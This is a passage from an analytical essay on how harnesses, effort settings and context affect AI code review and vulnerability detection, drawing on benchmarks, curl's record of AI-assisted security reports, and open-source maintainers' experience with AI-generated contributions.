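| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% → 32% | 91% → 73% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% → 30% | 68% → 60% | 10% |

The 6.5-fold difference for Sol therefore poorly predicts how a new harness would affect another model. Semgrep's harness also lowered precision for every model. For every 100 real flaws in the code, Sol found 48 more with the harness but raised about 61 more false alarms.

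The size of the gain is also uncertain for any one model. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) reports that its harness raised Opus 4.8's recall from 12.6% to 43.5%, a gain of 31 percentage points. In July the gain was 11 points. Semgrep acknowledges in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that IDOR results vary from run to run on any model.

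### Why comparing two products cannot isolate the model

Suppose that one product runs Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt and another runs Sol in Semgrep's harness. Their recall on the July figures would be 21% and 73%, a gap of 52 points. A buyer who saw only those two numbers might well credit the model. The other two combinations show how misleading that could be:

| Recall | Plain prompt | Semgrep's harness |
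|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 73% |

Replacing Opus with Sol adds 4 points in the plain harness and 41 in Semgrep's. Switching from the plain harness to Semgrep's adds 11 points for Opus and 48 for Sol. The model therefore accounts for 4 or 41 points of the 52-point gap between Opus in the plain harness and Sol in Semgrep's, depending on whether the model or the harness is changed first. A buyer who could compare only those two finished products couldn't calculate this range.

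Two days after its August benchmark, Semgrep (2026) published a comparison of its own product, Semgrep Multimodal, with Mythos in Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security. Semgrep Multimodal had a recall of 59.9%, against 13.9% for Mythos and 11.3% for Codex Security. It found 63 real flaws that Mythos missed, including 40 that Semgrep Multimodal found in all three of its runs. This is good evidence that Semgrep's product finds more insecure direct object references (IDORs), but it doesn't show that its model is better than Mythos, because Semgrep ran neither model in the other's harness.

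In June, Semgrep tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Security and measured 12.2% recall and 63.6% precision. In August, Mythos, a stronger model, had 13.9% recall and 80.0% precision in the same product. Mythos seems to have reduced false alarms without finding many more flaws, which suggests that Claude Security's broad search limited recall for both models. This comparison is approximate because the scoring or the product may have changed between the two tests.

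### DoorDash's reviewers with and without a scout

DoorDash uses a two-stage reviewer for its own code. A model called the scout reads the change and marks suspicious areas, then another model investigates them and drops the claims it can't confirm. DoorDash tested this design on 105 past pull requests. Its weighted scores count a critical problem eight times as much as a minor one.

| Main reviewer | Scout | Real findings | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | Cost per pull request |
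|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, high | none | 115 | 89.8% | 20.2% | $0.65 |
| Opus 4.8, high | Sonnet 4.6, high | 504 | 87.0% | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Opus 4.8, high | Kimi K2.6 | 396 | 82.3% | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| Opus 4.8, high | Sonnet 5, high | 226 | 80.8% | 32.9% | $5.06 |
| GPT-5.5, high | none | 164 | 84.1% | 30.7% | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, medium | 276 | 91.5% | 19.9% | $5.95 |
| GPT-5.5, high | Composer 2.5 | 267 | 91.1% | 19.6% | $4.68 |
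| GPT-5.5, medium | Composer 2.5 | 246 | 92.2% | 18.0% | $3.53 |

In DoorDash's headline comparison, its production reviewer made 504 real findings and GPT-5.5 working alone made 164. The two differ in their main model as well as in whether they use a scout. The Opus 4.8 results are closer to a controlled test. Adding Sonnet 4.6 as a scout for Opus 4.8 removed 42% of the weighted misses, although DoorDash notes that its configurations could also differ in their tools and in how they received context.

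A scout increased the number of real findings for GPT-5.5 but lowered its weighted recall from about 31% to 20%. The additional findings must have been mostly minor problems or duplicates, and the reviewer must have missed some serious problems that it had found without the scout. As with Semgrep's harness, the same kind of change helped one model much more than another.

The last two rows nominally differ only in the main reviewer's effort. Raising it from medium to high removed 2% of the weighted misses. On these pull requests, the right scout helped Opus far more than higher effort helped GPT-5.5.

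The scout also made each Opus review six times as expensive. Six Opus reviews without the scout would cost about the same, and DoorDash has found that repeated runs of one agent turn up additional real problems. DoorDash doesn't report how many problems those six reviews would find together, so some of the apparent benefit of the two-stage design could come from doing more work.

### Access to the repository and instructions for using it

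*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 reviews code better when it can read the whole repository and run code than when it sees only the diff. People who assessed its comments on recent open-source changes found that the added access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

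This result supports the view that missing context causes poor reviews, but OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so it's unclear which of them helped. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the reviewer. The same team found that changing only the instructions could make a model report either just the most certain, critical problems or as many findings as possible, so a model that leaves out minor defects may be following its prompt correctly.

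Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the trained reviewer could use. With a small budget, it found a large share of the known serious problems, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. However, the known problems came from comments that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test couldn't measure whether a larger budget helped find problems outside that set.

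Better tools can make reviews worse if the instructions don't suit them. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes replacing the reviewer's own search tools with those of Copilot's command-line program. In offline tests, reviews then cost more and caught fewer problems. Logs showed that the model browsed the repository broadly, as a programming assistant might, and kept irrelevant files in its context. GitHub rewrote the instructions to start from the diff, search for specific evidence and open only the relevant lines. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than with the old setup, at the same quality. A customer who saw only the poor reviews from the first attempt could easily have blamed the model.

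A model may also ignore the tools it has. *Wake 5* (2026) reports a security review of a blockchain program with 55 known bugs and 79 harmless cases. Tools that looked up definitions, references and callers did not improve recall for any of the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna used them in 96% of its runs but Terra in only 32%, so the test is weak evidence about whether they would have helped Terra. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that reviewing models with access to the full record of how an AI agent had written a change read about a tenth of it, and that this access raised average recall only from 23.0% to 25.9%.

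### When more code lowers the score

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on functions with known vulnerabilities. The models saw each function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. Many vulnerabilities depend on how functions interact, so the extra code should have helped.

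On C code, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy instead fell from 75.6% to 51.0% when the prompt included the functions that the tested function calls. GPT-5 Mini's fell from 90.5% to 79.5% when the prompt included the functions that call the tested function. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. GPT-4.1 Mini's two figures come from different sets of functions, because some had no called functions to add. On the 237 functions in all languages that it was tested on both with and without the called functions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 54%, still a large and statistically clear decline.

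Every function in the test was vulnerable, so "accuracy" is recall, and a model that called all code vulnerable would score 100%. The additional code may have made the GPT models less likely to flag code in general, which could have prevented false alarms on safe code, but Lira and colleagues tested no safe code. The models also couldn't choose what they read, unlike an agent that opens a file to answer a specific question.

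Code review shows a similar pattern. In *SWE-PRBench*, the independent researcher Deepak Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, and all of them did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added test signatures and other context. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues found that automatic search often retrieved irrelevant code, which left the reviewer no better off than with the diff alone. Giving the model more code is therefore worth testing after a poor review, but it does not reliably improve the result.

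### Misleading output from other tools

Some harnesses run a static analyser, a program that checks code without executing it, and pass its conclusions to the model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied what happens when those conclusions are wrong. They took pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions and attached notes about specific operations, some true and some false. The false notes marked missing checks as present or existing checks as missing. One placed a check on line 12, which contained only `return -1;`.

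True notes raised accuracy by 2 points, which could be due to chance. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, and for some models they raised it. A model tends to look for a check and find it when told that it is missing, but often doesn't look when told that it exists.

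Models seem to accept false assurances mostly because they don't check them. DeepSeek's model without reasoning disputed 80% of false alarms during its reviews but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check individual claims in a separate request, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. On 300 new pairs, adding this separate check raised the model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could be due to chance.

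All the models ran with reasoning off or at low effort, so the study can't show whether higher effort would make them check assurances. It did compare the same DeepSeek model at both settings. Without any notes, reasoning raised the share of vulnerable functions the model found from 45% to 78%, but lowered the share of patched functions it cleared from about 73% to 36%. With reasoning on, the model flagged more functions of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart.

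### Evidence that the model matters more

Semgrep's conclusion about harnesses does not hold on every task. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix issues in Python projects. Most models had run in only one harness, which made it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate the two, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and their combination for 5%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

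The model's and harness's shares depend on which models and harnesses are compared. The public runs date from 2023 to 2026, and models improved a lot over those years, which makes the model's share larger. Semgrep compared mostly recent models and included a harness built specifically to find vulnerabilities.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three recent open-weight models in three harnesses, with each model at its highest reasoning effort. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of harness explained 0.3%, and differences between tasks explained 32%. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

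Other coding results fit Semgrep's view better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when only the harness changed. Shi and colleagues report that on SWE-Test, the input-finding benchmark, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of tasks with feedback in Claude Code but 10.0% in the Terminus 2 harness. None of these four sources tests code review, so they mainly show that neither factor always matters more.

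### How the harness changes the effect of effort

An effort setting may make no difference if the harness divides the work into many small requests. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares Opus 5 with limits of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the high limit and 387 under the low one, so it rarely came near either limit. It used about 18,000 thinking tokens in total to write an initial program under both limits. If it had been required to write the whole program in a single request, the lower limit might have cut its thinking by more than three quarters.

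The tests an agent can run also matter. In Latitude's experiment, higher effort helped only when the agent couldn't test its own fix. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the effect of effort depends on feedback, but in their experiment, raising effort from low to high helped about as much with feedback as without it.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that changing the harness can alter the effect of an effort setting even when the task, model and prompt stay the same. If high effort doesn't help in one harness, a tester should therefore compare both effort levels again in the harness that will do the actual reviews. If high effort helps only there, the gain depends on both the effort setting and the harness, and no single percentage can separate their contributions.

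## What good and bad reports show about AI-generated work

People often use one bad AI report to answer three different questions:

1. Is this report any good?
2. What do typical users of AI tools produce?
3. What can the best available configuration do?

Checking the findings against the code answers the first question, regardless of the model's tier or effort level. A report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist is wrong even if the most expensive model wrote it at max effort. The second question is about the models and settings people actually use, and their habits in using them. A software project's maintainers can answer it for their own project by counting the reports they receive. Whether a stronger setting exists matters only for the third question.

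Maintainers who complain about false reports are usually talking about the second question. They have to deal with the reports they receive, even if a better model would have got them right.

### curl's record in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. At the time, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, but junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

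By 22 April 2026, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos*, curl was receiving reports about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. It confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly higher than in 2024, before the wave of AI reports. Of the other reports, a larger share than before identified a real bug.

At that rate, about five in six reports weren't vulnerabilities. curl was receiving more than four times as many reports as before 2025, so a similar confirmation rate meant that both the real vulnerabilities and the reports to reject or reclassify had more than quadrupled. In one week that month, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. Many reports from this period described ordinary bugs, and several pointed to unclear documentation. Stenberg expected curl to publish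 close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81.

For curl, the answer to the second question therefore changed completely in less than a year. The 2025 reports are no longer typical of AI, but Stenberg's complaint was accurate when he made it.

### Why the record can't isolate better models

When someone on social media asked Stenberg what curl had done to improve the reports, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". However, curl had recently made two changes that could affect who reported and why. It had closed the bounty, which removed a financial reason to send reports in bulk, and it had moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub and then back in March.

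Closing a bounty can raise the confirmation rate even if nobody's tools improve, because careless reporters leave. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 5 are real, and closing the bounty stops 70 of the false ones. The confirmation rate rises from 5% to 17%, but the number of reports falls to 30. At curl, the number of reports roughly doubled while the confirmation rate rose, so people were finding more real vulnerabilities, which the departure of careless reporters can't explain.

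More than twenty other projects confirmed the same trend in what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, and curl's bounty is unlikely to have affected them much. This is decent evidence that AI-assisted reporting improved in early 2026, but it can't show whether the cause was better models, better harnesses or more skilled users. Reporters rarely told curl which tool or model they had used, so almost none of these reports had a usable configuration record.

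Later figures are no easier to compare. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 (Stenberg, 2026), and since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. It has also made its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability stricter, so its confirmation rate could fall even if the quality of reports stayed the same.

### A top-tier model on well-examined code

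The Mythos report on curl, based on a scan of 178,000 lines of code, presented five vulnerabilities as confirmed, and curl's security team accepted one. According to a note at the top of the report, problems were unlikely to be found in the most heavily tested parts of the code, and the report listed none there. Stenberg warned against simply comparing the number of bugs each tool had found, because other AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes.

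A better tool can find fewer new bugs than a worse one if it runs second. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The first tool finds 60, and the maintainers fix them. A second tool that could have found 80 of the original 100, including 55 of the 60 already fixed, now finds only the other 25 of its 80.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. His conclusion was reasonable given what he received but, as he acknowledged, it is weak evidence about what Mythos could do on code that nobody had scanned before.

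The scan probably also missed at least one flaw. It reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes a use-after-free in every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0. Version 8.20.0 came out at the end of April, about a week before Stenberg received the report, so the scanned code very probably contained the flaw. The flaw was minor and depended on a rarely used option. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. If all 18 were in the scanned version, Mythos found one of them, a recall of 6%. SecurityWeek doesn't say how many were, so the true recall could be higher.

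In late May, in a passage quoted by Willison, Stenberg wrote that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl. The last one rated high severity dated from October 2023. Then, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 code that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. A malicious server could use it to run code on a computer uploading data to it, although Stenberg considers a successful attack extremely difficult. curl rated the flaw high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg doesn't say when the mistake entered the code, so it may not have been there for Mythos to find. Still, the discovery shows that the lack of serious findings in May didn't mean AI could find only minor flaws in curl.

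OSS Scanner is a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. After curl enrolled, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The table compares curl's verdicts on them with those on the Mythos report and on the reports that outsiders sent during 2026. (The averages for outsiders cover slightly different parts of the year.)

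| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos report | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |
| Outside reporters | hundreds | 15% to 16% | about 43% | about 42% |

OSS Scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, a precision of 91%, but its precision on vulnerabilities was only 11%. One finding had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He adds that human reporters also have trouble telling vulnerabilities from other problems.

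A low setting probably doesn't explain those 36 misclassified bugs, because Anthropic makes the model, built the service and ran the scan itself. It may use a cheaper configuration for a service that covers many projects, and Stenberg doesn't think it has said which model it uses. But Mythos made the same kind of mistake, and a better explanation for both is that the models lack the curl maintainers' criteria for what counts as a security problem. Many of the newer reports involve combinations of options that no real application would use. Giving the model curl's severity guidelines and a set of past decisions would be an easy way to test this explanation.

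### What typical users send

Reports to QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, also increased from about March 2026. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that false or worthless reports have become harder to identify because they are more plausible. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Maintainers worry that they could miss a real problem if they dismiss such reports too quickly.

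Bennée describes a report of nearly 4,000 words that includes its own test program. After reading for a while, a developer can work out that the complaint is about QEMU shutting down when someone feeds it corrupted data during a migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine. Bennée couldn't tell whether this was critical and expected an expert would have to look at it.

More plausible reports could take up more of maintainers' time even if fewer of them are false. Suppose a weak configuration produces 20 false reports, and a maintainer spends an hour rejecting them at 3 minutes each. A stronger one produces only 5, but each takes 45 minutes to disprove. The maintainer then spends 3 hours and 45 minutes on 75% fewer false reports. A comparison of configurations should therefore record how long each false report takes to reject, especially when the reports include long explanations.

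Even correct reports may not lead to a fix. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern code with too few maintainers, and Bennée doubts anyone will look at them. He asks people to disclose their use of AI, check and shorten its output, and propose a patch.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or labels. After 173 false matches were removed, 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects remained. The monthly number rose from five or fewer in early 2025 to 342 in May 2026.

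Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. The search selected pull requests that somebody had already labelled as bad, so this isn't the success rate of AI-written code in general. Two projects, Transformers and Click, supplied 42% of the sample. The true number of such pull requests may be higher than 1,786, since other projects may close them without using any of the search terms.

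The reasons for rejection are more useful for judging what a better model could change. Maintainers complained in 64 cases that the fix didn't work and in 42 that the build failed. A stronger configuration might have prevented some of those. In 141 cases, the pull request broke the project's AI policy. Some policies ban AI-generated contributions, and others require disclosure or a description written by a person, so higher effort would not have helped. Another 117 were marked only because they looked AI-generated to the maintainer. Raskin and colleagues write that most pull requests received no explanation, although their table lists only 439 without one.

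Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in just 13.9% of the pull requests. The study therefore can't show which models or settings were common, or even that every flagged pull request came from AI. Inexperienced people may have written some of them.

*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) is more favourable. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library involve AI, and writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one maintainer's estimate from a single project, but it includes the good contributions that a search for "slop" leaves out.

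### Thousands of findings and 99 reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried having people review AI findings before sending them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) that a pilot called Codename MDASH reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a trial in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the problems by hand and worked out fixes, which took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in releases.

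If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one in 20 raw findings became a report. Many of the discarded findings were duplicates and others may have been real but minor, so this fraction doesn't measure the model's precision. The 55 fixes don't measure the precision of the final reports either, because maintainers may not have got to the rest.

The pilot shows how much a reader's opinion of AI depends on what happens after the model finishes. A maintainer who received the 99 reports would probably think well of the model, while one who received the thousands of raw findings might call them slop, even though the model and its settings were the same. Microsoft had a commercial reason to publish the good version, since it announced the next model in the series at the same time.

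The checking also saves time, which a stronger setting might not do. An ImageMagick maintainer who took part said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, the 120 issues one account sent to QEMU would take 60 to 120 hours to read.

### "Use a higher setting"

"Use a higher setting" is impossible to refute when it is the answer to every failure. If high effort fails, someone defending this advice can suggest xhigh, then max, then a higher tier, and then the next model to be released.

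The claim becomes testable if the defender names the configuration and the result that would count as failure before the rerun. For example, a defender might predict that Opus 5.5 at xhigh effort in Claude Code, with access to the whole repository, will report the disputed flaw in at least two of five runs. This configuration has a 91% chance of passing if its true hit rate is 60%, and an 8% chance if its true hit rate is 10%. The prediction should also limit the number of false findings, because a run that flags every function would otherwise pass.

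If the configuration fails, the defender can try another but has to report both results. If ten configurations each find the flaw only 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one will pass. A defender who published only that pass would seem to have shown that the right setting solves the problem.

### Undisclosed cheap runs and showcased successes

A critic who runs a small model at low effort, hides the settings and publishes the failure as "what AI does" makes the same mistake, because readers can't tell which model or settings produced it. A company also makes this mistake when it publishes one impressive discovery without saying how many runs it took, since it, like the critic, chose its example after seeing the result.

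Such examples are easy to produce. A configuration that finds a flaw 90% of the time has an 88% chance of missing it at least once in 20 runs. One that finds it only 3% of the time has a 78% chance of finding it at least once in 50 runs. If only that miss and that success were published, the first configuration would look useless and the second excellent.

A single case can still prove that a tool is capable of something. The HTTP/2 flaw in curl came with a reproducible demonstration, so it proves that Anthropic's scanner, used by a person, can find a serious vulnerability in heavily tested code. It doesn't show how often the scanner finds such flaws or how many false findings accompanied this one. Mythos's hit rate was likewise unknown in the dispute over Mythos and small models.

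A cheap run at default settings is also fair evidence of what typical users get, if the critic discloses the setup. A defender's reply that max effort would have done better addresses the third question and doesn't refute the critic's answer to the second.

### Who should pay for the rerun

The main reasons for making authors verify their own reports are that they chose the configuration, have the logs, and may be able to check a suspected flaw with less work than a maintainer. Running a model again on one flaw may cost less than a dollar, while a maintainer may need an hour to reject the report. If authors don't have to check their work, they can send out hundreds of reports and leave maintainers to check them. Some projects already require evidence in advance. For example, Refined GitHub, a browser extension, automatically closes pull requests that don't include proof of testing.

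However, strict requirements can keep out honest newcomers. LeadDev reports that Stenberg has rejected requiring reporters to pay a deposit. The measures in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* mostly make unwanted contributions easier to handle. They include temporary limits on who can contribute and, soon, a way to delete pull requests. Neither measure shows whether a better configuration would have produced a better report.

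The argument for making the critic pay for a rerun depends on what the critic claims. A critic who calls one report wrong needs only to show the error, but one who uses it to argue that AI can't do security analysis is making a claim about the best configurations and should test at least one of them. The report's author can't reasonably be expected to rerun the analysis at every setting a critic might name, especially since one long run at max effort can cost more than $150, as Huryn's tests showed.

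It seems fairest for people to support their own claims. The report's author should show that the flaw is real, preferably with a test that reproduces it. Anyone who claims that another setting would or wouldn't have changed the result should run that comparison, whether they are criticizing AI or defending it. The maintainer who received the report makes neither claim, so they have no obligation to rerun the analysis.

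This rule can't be followed when the person making the claim can't access the model. Stenberg never got direct access to Mythos, so he couldn't have tested whether another setting would have avoided the three false positives. A company that promotes a model while restricting access should pay for such tests, or at least publish the settings and the number of runs behind its examples.
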